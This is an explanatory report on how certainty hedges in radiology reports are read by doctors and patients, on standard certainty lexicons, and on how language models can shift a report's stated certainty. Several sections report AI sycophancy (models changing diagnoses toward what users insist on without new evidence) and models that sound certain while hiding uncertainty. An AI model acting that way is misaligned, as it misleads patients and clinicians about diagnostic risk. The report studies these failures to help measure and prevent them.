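# How easily the stated certainty in AI-written medical reports can be shifted, and whether structured probabilities prevent it

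## What a hedge does in a medical report, and what it means to manipulate one

A radiology report is a doctor's written interpretation of a medical image such as an X-ray or CT scan. The images are often ambiguous, so radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading them, qualify much of what they write. For example, a radiologist might write "Patchy opacity at the right lung base, possible pneumonia" in a chest X-ray report. The opacity (a pale area where healthy lung would look dark) and the pneumonia (a lung infection) are both findings, which are observations or diagnoses that a report describes as present, absent or uncertain. "Possible" is a hedge, a word or phrase that expresses doubt about a finding.

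The choice of hedge affects treatment. Zewe writes in *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* that a doctor might order a follow-up CT scan for "possible" pneumonia but prescribe antibiotics immediately for "likely" pneumonia. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft such sentences, rewrite them for patients and answer questions about them. Any of these steps can change "possible" to "likely" or "unlikely", even though the X-ray is the same.

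### The report and its readers

The American College of Radiology (ACR) suggests a standard layout. The report begins with details of the patient and the examination, then gives relevant clinical information, such as the patient's symptoms and the referring doctor's question. The findings section describes what the radiologist sees, and the body of the report also covers the limits of the examination and any comparison with earlier scans. The impression gives the conclusion, where the ACR asks for a specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the appearance) when appropriate, and suggestions for further tests where they would settle the matter. In the invented report, the opacity is a finding and "possible pneumonia" is the impression.

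Doctors are more likely to read the impression, or conclusion, than any other section. Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, surveyed 1,253 French physicians about CT and MRI reports. Of these, 81% always read the conclusion and about 38% always read the findings. More than half (55.7%) copy the conclusion word for word into their own notes, and another 39.5% reword or shorten it. Only 7.4% of the physicians invited took part and most were under 35, so the exact percentages may not hold for other doctors or for X-ray reports. Still, these habits mean that a hedge in the impression often ends up in the patient's record, and that people were rewording hedges long before language models did.

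Patients now read their reports too. A US law, the 21st Century Cures Act, requires health care organisations to release test results immediately, and the Mayo Clinic dropped its 36-hour delay in January 2022. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) found that Mayo outpatients who opened their reports within a day did so a median of 1.1 hours after release. *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) cites research in which patients saw 44% of reports before the doctor who had ordered the scan did. A patient who reads the report first has to interpret a phrase like "possible pneumonia" without a doctor's help.

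### Where language models come in

Some AI systems draft the report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,980 X-ray interpretations in live care, all made by radiologists working from an AI draft. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and radiologists who reviewed the reports found no change in clinical accuracy or text quality. The company press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes newer software that combines the current scan with earlier scans, earlier reports and the patient's history, and leaves the radiologist to edit and approve the result. US regulators have not cleared the software for clinical use.

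Drafting can also start later in the process. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) recommends that models draft impressions only from findings that a radiologist has confirmed or that link back to evidence. A model working from confirmed findings should carry over the degree of doubt that someone else has already settled on, rather than decide from the image how doubtful the pneumonia is.

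Simplifying reports for patients is the best-studied use. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, pooled 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated the simplified versions 4.04 for understandability on a five-point scale, against 2.16 for the originals. Clinicians found errors in 7.2% of the simplified reports and clinically significant errors in 0.9%, though the latter figure comes from only two studies. A pooled error rate is of limited use for measuring changes in stated certainty, because it counts a wrong body part and a lost "possible" equally, and a reviewer may not count the lost "possible" at all.

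A report's stated certainty can also shift when a patient discusses it with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that has let US users connect their medical records to ChatGPT and discuss them since July 2026. Morris Panner, the president of an imaging software company, told Imaging Technology News that he had given a model the results of his own scan. The reply was that in general he looked fine, with a question or two that he might ask a doctor. That may have been a faithful summary, but nobody can tell without the original report, so every test of this problem needs both the original text and the model's version.

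### Three quantities behind one word

Suppose a model drafts "possible pneumonia", a radiologist signs it, a family doctor reads it and the patient asks a chatbot what it means. At least three quantities are involved, and people easily confuse them.

The model's internal confidence is the probability its computations assign to the finding. Researchers have to estimate this, either by asking a yes-or-no question about pneumonia and reading off the probability the model assigns to "yes", or by having it answer ten times and counting how often pneumonia comes up. Suppose the estimate is 40%. When a radiologist writes the report, the equivalent is the radiologist's private judgement.

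Stated certainty is how sure the wording makes the author sound that the finding is present. Here the wording is "possible", but the AI could have written "likely" or "40%" with the same internal confidence.

Perceived probability is the probability a reader takes the hedge to convey. The family doctor might read "possible" as 30% and the frightened patient might read it as 70%. Such a gap is realistic. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

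These quantities differ in practice. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them in 23 small and medium-sized open models that answered general-knowledge questions in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options tracked correctness best, followed by hedged sentences and then by percentages the models wrote out. In free text, the average probability of the generated words tracked correctness less well than the hedges did, apparently because it mostly reflects how fluent the text is. A radiology report is free text, so researchers cannot simply use the probabilities of its words as a reliable measure of the model's confidence.

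A confidence statement also may not measure what a doctor wants to know. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that models' reported confidence predicted whether they would later stand by an answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If this holds for radiology, "likely pneumonia" may indicate that the model is ready to commit to that diagnosis, not that most such patients have pneumonia.

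### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the findings prove true. If a radiologist gives a 40% chance of pneumonia on each of 100 X-rays, about 40 of those patients should have it. The radiologist was overconfident about pneumonia if only 20 do, and underconfident if 60 do. Measuring calibration requires many reports with known outcomes, because a single patient either has pneumonia or does not. For hedges, it also requires a rule that turns words into numbers.

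Zewe describes research in which radiologists were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. Comparing a rewrite with the radiologist's report can therefore show whether the rewrite kept the meaning, but it can't guarantee that the meaning was right.

Calibration alone is also too weak a goal. If 30 of 100 X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, a model that gives 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better model gives 60% to 40 of the X-rays, 24 of which show pneumonia, and 10% to the other 60, 6 of which do. It is just as well calibrated, and it separates the sick from the well. If worried users then persuade the model to raise its estimate from 10% to 60% on 30 of the low-risk X-rays, including 3 real cases, the 60% group will contain 70 patients, of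 whom 27, or 39%, have pneumonia. The model is then no longer calibrated, even though the images are the same.

### Manipulation and proper revision

In this report, manipulating a hedge means changing the stated certainty of a finding when no new medical evidence warrants the change. The definition applies whether or not the change is intended. It covers certainty distortion, in which a rewrite meant to preserve meaning alters the certainty, and conversational steering, in which a user's remarks shift the model's stated certainty without adding medical information.

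Plenty of changes are proper. Suppose the patient with the opacity turns out to have a fever. CAR's *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), guidance from the Canadian Association of Radiologists, notes that clinical context can help a radiologist narrow a long list of diagnoses to a few likely ones. A little arithmetic shows by how much a probability should move. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, can be written with odds:

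new odds = old odds × (how common the evidence is with pneumonia ÷ how common it is without)

A 40% probability of pneumonia is odds of 2 to 3. If fever is twice as common in patients with this kind of opacity who have pneumonia as in those who don't, a fever raises the odds to 4 to 3, or about 57%. "Likely" may now be fair, but calling pneumonia "definite" at 57% would count as manipulation, even though real evidence prompted the change. If an X-ray from two years ago shows the identical opacity, an old scar becomes a much better explanation. If such a match is ten times rarer with pneumonia than without it, the original 40% falls to about 6%, or odds of 2 to 30.

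Now suppose the patient adds only, "I'm sure it's pneumonia." If this patient would have said so with or without the disease, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 40%. Other cases fall in between. A second radiologist's opinion of the same image carries some weight, because a competent reader names pneumonia more often when it is present. A user may also point to a shadow that the model overlooked. The shadow was already in the image, but the model can properly revise its estimate after taking it into account. A clean experiment has to exclude such cases or work out how far the model should have moved. *BASIL* (2025) does the latter, using a Bayesian framework that separates undue deference from rational updating without needing to know the correct answer.

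Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a revision should be judged by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the diagnosis later proves right, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can happen to be true. The patient who insisted on pneumonia may well have it, but a model that changed "possible" to "definite" because of that insistence still did something it should not repeat with other patients.

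This kind of deference is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to move toward what the user believes or wants. There is little evidence that it comes from a wish to please, as the word suggests. Shapira and colleagues told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. They found that a user's false claim distorted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. They think the models treat the claim as information and give it far too much weight.

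If they are right, a model that hardly ever changes its answer is no solution. In one comparison, which used general exam questions without images, half of the suggestions were wrong answers and half corrected the model's own mistakes. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus looks much safer judged by the user suggestions alone, but it also failed to adopt most suggestions from the source described as reliable. The equivalent in radiology would be a model that keeps to "possible pneumonia" after the old scan arrives, and that model would score highly on a test that counts only resistance to users.

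### Both directions, with and without intent

If a report overstates "possible pneumonia" as "pneumonia", the patient may take antibiotics for what is only a lung scar. If it adds too much doubt and says "pneumonia cannot be entirely excluded", a doctor may delay treatment that the original wording would have prompted. Overstatement is the more familiar error because of studies of overconfident AI, but it is just as serious a failure when a nervous patient persuades a model to say "probably nothing".

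Some people will try to change how certain a report sounds on purpose. A patient may want a prescription. The ACR points out that insurers, employers and sometimes lawyers send people for imaging, and any of them may gain or lose money depending on how firm a finding sounds. Probably more often, the change is unintended. A model that simplifies the invented report might remove the hedge along with the jargon and write "you have a chest infection" because the sentence is short and clear.

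People do this too. Ulmer and colleagues describe speakers who hedge to be polite or to limit the blame if they turn out wrong, and who sound surer than they are to persuade. Alabed and colleagues worry that radiologists who expect patients to read their reports will soften them, for instance by recommending referral to a specialist team meeting when they mean cancer. Models learn from text that people wrote under these pressures, so we should expect them to have some of the same habits.

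Hedges are still appropriate when a diagnosis is uncertain. CAR describes the ideal report as one that gives either the radiologist's opinion or an explanation of the limitations, with suggestions for other tests when necessary. If 40 in 100 patients with a certain opacity have pneumonia, "possible" is accurate for all 100. If a model wrote "pneumonia" for every patient, its reports would be easier to read, but 60 of them would be wrong.

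## Measuring what probability readers attach to a hedge

For more than 25 years, researchers have asked doctors, and later patients, what phrases such as "possible pneumonia" convey. The answers matter for judging language models, because replacing one hedge with another changes the message only if readers attach different probabilities to the two.

### Two ways to ask

One method is to have respondents rank phrases from most to least certain. If nearly everyone places "likely" above "possible", a rewrite that turns "possible" into "likely" has raised the stated certainty. The ranking doesn't show by how much. A doctor who reads "likely" as 90% and "possible" as 60% gives the same ranking as one who reads them as 50% and 10%. Ranking also forces a doctor who reads "suspicious for" and "concerning for" as 75% each to put one of them first, and such arbitrary choices look like disagreement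 when researchers compare the rankings.

In the other method, respondents assign each phrase a probability, usually by picking a band such as 51–75%, but sometimes by writing a percentage or marking a point on a line. Researchers can later compare these numbers with how often the findings prove true. When respondents pick bands, the result depends on where the bands fall. With bands of 26–50% and 51–75%, two doctors who read "may represent" as 27% and 49% appear to agree, while two who read it as 49% and 52% appear to disagree.

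The method can affect how much readers appear to agree. A 2003 study by Khorasani, Bates and colleagues used ranking, with 15 phrases according to *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*. In *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues describe the agreement in that study as poor, but point out that so many phrases are hard to rank consistently. They instead asked radiologists to sort 26 phrases into five bands: under 10%, about 25%, about 50%, about 75% and over 90%. Of the 107 invited, 54 replied, and they sorted the phrases fairly consistently.

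Researchers can also name a level of certainty and ask radiologists which phrase they would write for it. *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019) did this with 16 phrases and six levels, and 142 of 239 radiologists at one hospital replied. About half (50.7%) chose "may represent" for an intermediate likelihood, but only 31% chose "most likely", the most popular phrase for a high likelihood. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.217. So radiologists use different words for the same degree of confidence, but they don't necessarily misread each other, because a radiologist who would never write "probable" may still understand what a colleague means by it.

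### Where doctors agree and where they scatter

Doctors agree most about phrases near the two ends of the scale. In the 2003 ranking, radiologists agreed most on "diagnostic of" and "unlikely". In the survey by Lakhani and colleagues, every respondent put "very unlikely" in the lowest band, and "diagnostic of" averaged 4.95 out of 5. In *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists* (2016), Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues asked primary care physicians and radiologists how likely metastatic disease (cancer that has spread) was, given each of ten phrases in a hypothetical report. A high percentage of each group read "diagnostic for" and "represents" as 100%.

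Readers agree less on weaker phrases. "Not excluded" had the widest spread in the five-band survey: some radiologists took it to mean almost no chance, and others about one chance in four or more. Interpretations of "may represent" differ between surveys. The radiologists who sorted 26 phrases put it at about 50%, whereas many of the doctors whom Gunn and colleagues surveyed put it in the lowest available band, 0–25%. The second group was judging a report about cancer, which may explain part of the difference.

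Different specialties mostly give similar answers on average. *Are We Speaking the Same Language?* (Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians on 18 phrases and found a significant difference for only one, "compatible with", which radiologists took to be stronger. With 74 respondents, the survey could have missed smaller differences. Radiologists and emergency physicians also interpreted "compatible with" differently in the *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), as did radiologists and primary care physicians in the metastatic disease survey. A radiologist who writes "compatible with pneumonia" may mean that the patient probably has pneumonia, while the doctor who ordered the scan may understand only that the image doesn't rule it out.

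The evidence on "probable" is less consistent. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, compared 33 radiologists with 67 other doctors and medical students. Most people in both groups chose the same probability range for 26 of 36 items, but the groups differed on the other ten, including "probable" and "suggestive of".

Individual readers can also vary widely even when group averages are similar. In the multicentre survey, which asked for percentages, the two specialties differed little on average, but the answers within each ranged widely. The researchers advise radiologists to avoid such phrases or define them. In *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, radiologists gave "suggestive of" a mean score of 7.8 and referring physicians gave it 7.59, but individual scores also varied widely. This variation matters because a patient's report usually goes to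 only one or two doctors, whose interpretation may be far from the average.

One doctor's reading of a hedge can also change over time. In an early test, 11 clinicians marked the probability of 18 common expressions on a line, then repeated the task on later occasions at least a week apart. Answers varied considerably between clinicians, and for many expressions the same clinician gave different answers on different days. The most consistent answers were for "absent", "excludes", "unlikely", "probable", "certain" and "definite". A test of rewriting therefore needs to measure how much readers' estimates change when they see the same sentence twice. If they change by ten points, a ten-point change after a rewrite is not evidence that the rewrite had an effect.

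### Patients read the same phrases differently

*For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) reports a survey that put ten phrases about metastatic disease to radiologists and to patients waiting for scans. Replies came from 115 of the 138 patients invited and 59 of the 133 radiologists. The two groups differed significantly on eight of the phrases.

| Phrase about metastatic disease | Patients' median band | Radiologists' median band | Significant difference |
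|---|---|---|---|
| "diagnostic for" | 76–99% | 100% | yes |
| "represent" | 76–99% | 100% | yes |
| "probably" | 100% | 76–99% | yes |
| "likely represent" | 51–75% | 76–99% | yes |
| "consistent with" | 51–75% | 76–99% | yes |
| "compatible with" | 51–75% | 76–99% | yes |
| "concerning for" | 51–75% | 51–75% | no |
| "suspicious for" | 26–50% | 51–75% | yes |
| "may represent" | 51–75% | 26–50% | no |
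| "cannot be excluded" | 26–50% | 26–50% | yes |

Even the phrases doctors agree on most, "diagnostic for" and "represent", sounded less certain to patients than to doctors. Patients also took "probably metastatic disease" to be more certain than "represent metastatic disease". The intervals Ridley prints beside the medians seem to be for averages, and they put the two phrases in the same order. Perhaps patients associate the everyday word "probably" with bad news, whereas "represent" sounds like jargon, though the survey can't confirm this. If a model simplified "represents metastatic disease" to "probably metastatic disease", a radiologist checking the rewrite would conclude that it had lost certainty, but a patient might find it more certain than the original.

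### How often radiologists use these phrases

At one academic medical centre, 159,151 of 370,881 radiology reports from 2016 (43%) contained at least one phrase conveying diagnostic certainty. Among CT reports the share was 68%. The count includes firm phrases such as "diagnostic of", so it overstates how many reports hedge, but probably not by much. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* found that 2,071 of 5,598 abdominal imaging reports (37%) used at least one of 16 such phrases. The most common were "likely" and "may represent". Earlier surveys had found good agreement among doctors on "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely", but only 119 of the 2,071 reports (6%) used any of these three.

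These percentages depend on which terms the researchers count as uncertain. AuntMinnie's *Radiology reports prone to language variability* quotes a speaker who found qualifiers in two out of three positive reports, most often "appears to be". In *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?*, the most frequent group of uncertain terms was "not shown" and similar phrases, with 221 occurrences, though many readers would take "fracture not shown" to mean that there is no fracture.

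### Why one phrase carries several probabilities

Personal habit is the best-supported explanation, at least for writers. In the abdominal study, the share of reports with a certainty phrase that used one of the three well-understood phrases ranged from 0% to 14% among senior radiologists in the same department. In the larger count of 370,881 reports, physicians also differed in ways that the type of scan, the subspecialty and the presence of a trainee could not explain. A family doctor who has worked with one radiologist for years may learn what probability that person means by "likely". A language model trained on thousands of radiologists' reports has no single habit for the doctor to learn, although this is conjecture.

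The words around a hedge matter too. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites work by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst". This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning a tumour, because "benign cyst" is also a firmer diagnosis than "most likely a cyst". To do that, researchers would have to show readers "most likely a cyst" with and without the remark about a tumour.

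A phrase can also mean different things for different diseases. A Stanford team took the 11 most common modifiers from 250 chest X-ray reports and asked 20 radiologists and 20 internists to assign each a percentage when paired with a diagnosis of either heart failure or lung cancer. The doctors attached higher probabilities to the same words when the diagnosis was heart failure, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Communication emphasis churns lexicon polemics*. Heart failure is the more common diagnosis in many hospitals, so readers may start from a higher base rate, the share of such patients who have the disease before anyone looks at the image. Or they may assume that a radiologist will mention lung cancer even when it is improbable, because it is the more frightening diagnosis. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

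Avalanche forecasting offers some support for the base-rate explanation. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, including one who took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The researchers suggest that some forecasters regard even a 10% chance as high because avalanches are rare. A radiologist might use "likely" in the same way for a rare tumour, but nobody has shown this directly.

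Radiologists often joke that they hedge for legal protection, but this motive is poorly documented. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) argues that a remark such as "not entirely excluded" passes legal responsibility back to the doctor who ordered the scan. The abdominal study instead attributes hedging to real clinical uncertainty, and adds that radiologists have recognised that vague wording doesn't protect them in court. The wide spread of answers for "not excluded" may partly reflect a split between readers who treat "cannot exclude" as a disclaimer and readers who take it as a warning. This too is conjecture, as none of these surveys asked respondents why they chose their answers.

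### When the hedge comes from an AI

When a patient asks a chatbot what a hedge means, the reply depends on the chatbot. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested four chatbots that were current in March 2025. Pooled results from earlier surveys of people put "possible" at 43% and "likely" at 72%. The chatbots' average estimates for "likely" were similar, at 67% to 74%, but those for "possible" ranged from 14% to 56%. Anxious wording or a more severe condition significantly changed the estimates for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and phrase. Without an instruction to give a number, three of the four chatbots declined to give one in more than three quarters of their replies.

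*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when an AI hedges. It gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

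| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges produced significant differences from the unhedged AI. Radiologists hedge impersonally, so the weaker result for impersonal hedges is more relevant here. Within the impersonal group, people still agreed with fewer of the hedged answers (70.9%) than the unhedged ones (84.7%). Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was wrong. People probably did better because hedges prompted them to check. In the first-person group, they reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

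In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people how likely they thought it was that a model's answer to a general-knowledge question was correct. The models, from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generation, explained their answers in their usual style. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The models' explanations left out uncertainty that was present in their internal probabilities.

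In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose in that order. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting errors. If the same holds for medical reports, a patient-friendly rewrite that keeps "possible pneumonia" but adds a paragraph explaining pneumonia could make the diagnosis seem more certain, and checking only the hedge would miss this.

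Small differences in phrasing can also matter. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably rests on about 25 responses. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large to be. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a similar effect when an AI suggested moves in a board task. Hedged messages lowered perceived confidence by 27.3 points and acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points, though the second result only just reached significance.

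A recent survey about medical chatbots seems to contradict all this. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn, some confident and some tentative. People rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a 7-point scale, and the five accurate confident replies averaged 5.39, while the five accurate tentative ones averaged 5.33. This is weak evidence that tone has no effect, because the replies also differed in content and everyone saw them in the same order. The hedges may also have been too subtle. One reply classed as tentative began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which is far less noticeable than "I'm not sure", and patients in the radiology survey took "probably" to mean close to certain. Most hedges in radiology reports are similarly subtle.

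There is less evidence from clinicians, and most of it concerns whether they follow an AI's advice, regardless of its tone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of case questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. A supporting citation raised the rate at which physicians adopted correct advice from 34% to 77%, but lowered the rate at which they resisted wrong advice from 92% to 35%. A citation can evidently make a statement more persuasive without firmer wording. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were much harder to persuade, switching to correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been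 wrong.

Interviews suggest that many clinicians rarely see an AI express uncertainty unprompted. German trainees in general practice, in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, described models that sounded certain and gave their limits only when challenged. A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Whether doctors would act differently if it did is still largely untested. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of doctors examining the oesophagus with AI help, 16.4% of decision changes were errors that followed incorrect AI advice. The researchers suggest that the AI could display a probability with each prediction, but they leave the question of whether doctors would heed it to future work.

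## Choosing a standard vocabulary of certainty

Because readers disagree about what hedges mean, some hospitals have fixed the meanings themselves. They use a certainty lexicon, a short agreed list of phrases that gives each one a probability or a range. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York has used this one since 2009:

| Phrase | Probability of the finding |
|---|---|
| "consistent with" | over 90% |
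| "suspicious for" or "probable" | about 75% |
| "possible" | about 50% |
| "less likely" | about 25% |
| "unlikely" | under 10% |

Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, explain that the centre includes the lexicon in every radiology report. Readers need it because several of the phrases mean something different in ordinary use. Patients waiting for scans, for instance, thought "consistent with" and "suspicious for" expressed less certainty than the lexicon assigns them. Radiologists can misinterpret the phrases too. When Lakhani and colleagues asked radiologists to sort phrases into five similar bands, "unlikely" averaged 1.84, where 1 stood for under 10% and 2 for about 25%. Most of them must have put "unlikely" at about 25%, which is the lexicon's value for "less likely".

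The printed key helps only if it stays with the words it defines. Many doctors copy only the conclusion into the patient's notes, which leaves out a key printed elsewhere in the report. The key is also lost if a patient pastes only the impression into a chatbot, which must then interpret "possible" without it.

### Testing the lexicon on prostate scans

In a conference poster, Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) looked at how the centre's radiologists reported on prostate MRI whether a cancer had grown through the capsule, the outer layer of the prostate. In reports from 2007, before the lexicon, they counted 49 terms for certainty, which they condensed to 20 groups for analysis. The journal version, *Value of a standardized lexicon for reporting levels of diagnostic certainty*, covers fewer patients from the earlier period (254) and reports 38 terms. In 211 patients scanned after the centre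 adopted the lexicon, radiologists used one of its five levels 85.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, according to the poster, they described where the tumour lay in relation to the capsule and used no lexicon term.

All these men had their prostates removed, which let pathologists check whether the cancer had spread through the capsule. The poster shows that it had spread more often in men whose reports used firmer terms. Wibmer and colleagues summarise this result as an AUC of 0.852. This means that if you randomly pick one man whose cancer had spread and one whose cancer had not, there is about an 85% chance that the first man's report uses the firmer term, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by guessing.

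An AUC measures only whether the terms are in the right order, so it can be high even when their probabilities are wrong. Suppose the cancer had spread in 60% of the men with "consistent with" in their reports, 40% of those with "probable" and 20% of those with "possible". The terms would still separate the men well, but each would greatly overstate the risk.

The accuracy was also similar to that in earlier studies of prostate MRI, so there is no sign that the lexicon made radiologists better at reading scans. The number of expressions they used did clearly change. The study didn't test whether surgeons understood the new reports better.

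### The Brigham scale and the problem of uptake

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston developed its own diagnostic certainty scale. A committee with members from each radiology subspecialty drew up a list of recommended terms and a list of terms to avoid, which Sloan Kettering's table lacks. The hospital put the scale online, and twelve radiologists volunteered to try it. Over 22 weeks, 85.8% of the certainty terms in their impressions were recommended, up from 80.0% in the same weeks a year earlier. The share rose significantly for eight of the twelve. This is a small gain from a high starting point among radiologists who had volunteered.

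Wider adoption was slower. The hospital's abdominal radiologists could insert the scale at the end of a report, which gives readers a printed key like Sloan Kettering's. Among reports that contained a certainty phrase, the share that included the scale rose from 3.6% in the first month to 40.1% after two years. The odds that an X-ray report included it were only 0.38 times those for a CT report, which is discouraging for a scheme meant to help with chest X-rays. Use of the scale also differed greatly between radiologists. The researchers concluded that the hospital would probably need stronger measures, such as building the scale into report templates. Training is another option. In *Diagnostic Certainty Scale*, Shinagare (2021) offered an online course for radiologists and trainees across the Mass General Brigham health system.

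Doctors who receive reports tend to like the idea of a standard lexicon more than doctors who write them. In the cancer centre survey in *Communication in radiology*, 86% of referring physicians welcomed one. Among radiologists, 28% were only partly receptive and 4% disapproved, with almost no difference between trainees and specialists. McCoubrie (2026) notes in *The rules of actionable reporting* that standard lexicons are still not widely used.

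A language model that drafts reports would presumably keep to five phrases more easily than a department of radiologists would. But using "probable" consistently is only useful if the model uses it for findings that are about 75% likely.

### Categories that come with an action

In breast imaging, regulation solved the problem of getting radiologists to adopt a standard vocabulary. The American College of Radiology published the first version of its Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) in 1992, and a 1999 US regulation made a final BI-RADS category compulsory in every mammography report. Each category combines a range of cancer risk with a usual next step. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) reports that the latest edition keeps the definitions and risk ranges of categories 0 to 5.

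| Category | Meaning | Risk of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | not yet assessed | More imaging, or comparison with earlier scans |
| 1 | Negative | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up imaging at six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
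| 4B | Moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | known | Treatment, usually surgery |

The Sloan Kettering and Brigham lexicons work for any finding. BI-RADS covers only breast cancer, so its category boundaries can match the probabilities at which the next step in care changes. A woman with a 1% risk of cancer has another scan in six months, while a woman with a 5% risk has a biopsy. The Sloan Kettering term for both risks would be "unlikely". A doctor can learn from a general lexicon's terms how probable a finding is, but still has to know what probability justifies acting, and for cancer that may be very low.

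When each category is tied to an action, a radiologist who wants to spare a frail patient a biopsy might be tempted to choose category 3 instead of 4A. The 2025 edition separates the two decisions, so the radiologist assigns the category from the images and the doctors can then recommend different care for patients in the same category. That should make it easier to state the risk honestly when someone wants a particular treatment, though Kaplan and Aydemir caution that most of the evidence behind the new edition comes from older versions.

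### How many terms, and how wide

A hospital that wants its own lexicon first has to decide how many levels to include. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (Horvat, Moraes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian panel that adapted the Sloan Kettering table and reduced it to four levels: over 90%, about 75%, about 50% and under 25%. Results from Grant and colleagues give some support for having fewer levels at the bottom. "Diagnostic of" and "most likely" stood out as the most specific terms for over 90% and about 75%, but no phrase stood out for 50% or below.

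*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes another recent proposal, the "2025 Certainty Scale" from an American College of Radiology panel, in which "very likely" means over 95% and "equivocal" means anything from 25% to 75%. Radiologists would rarely disagree about whether a finding belongs in such a broad band. But anyone using this scale to test whether a chatbot gives in to an insistent patient would miss a shift from 30% to 70%, because both count as "equivocal".

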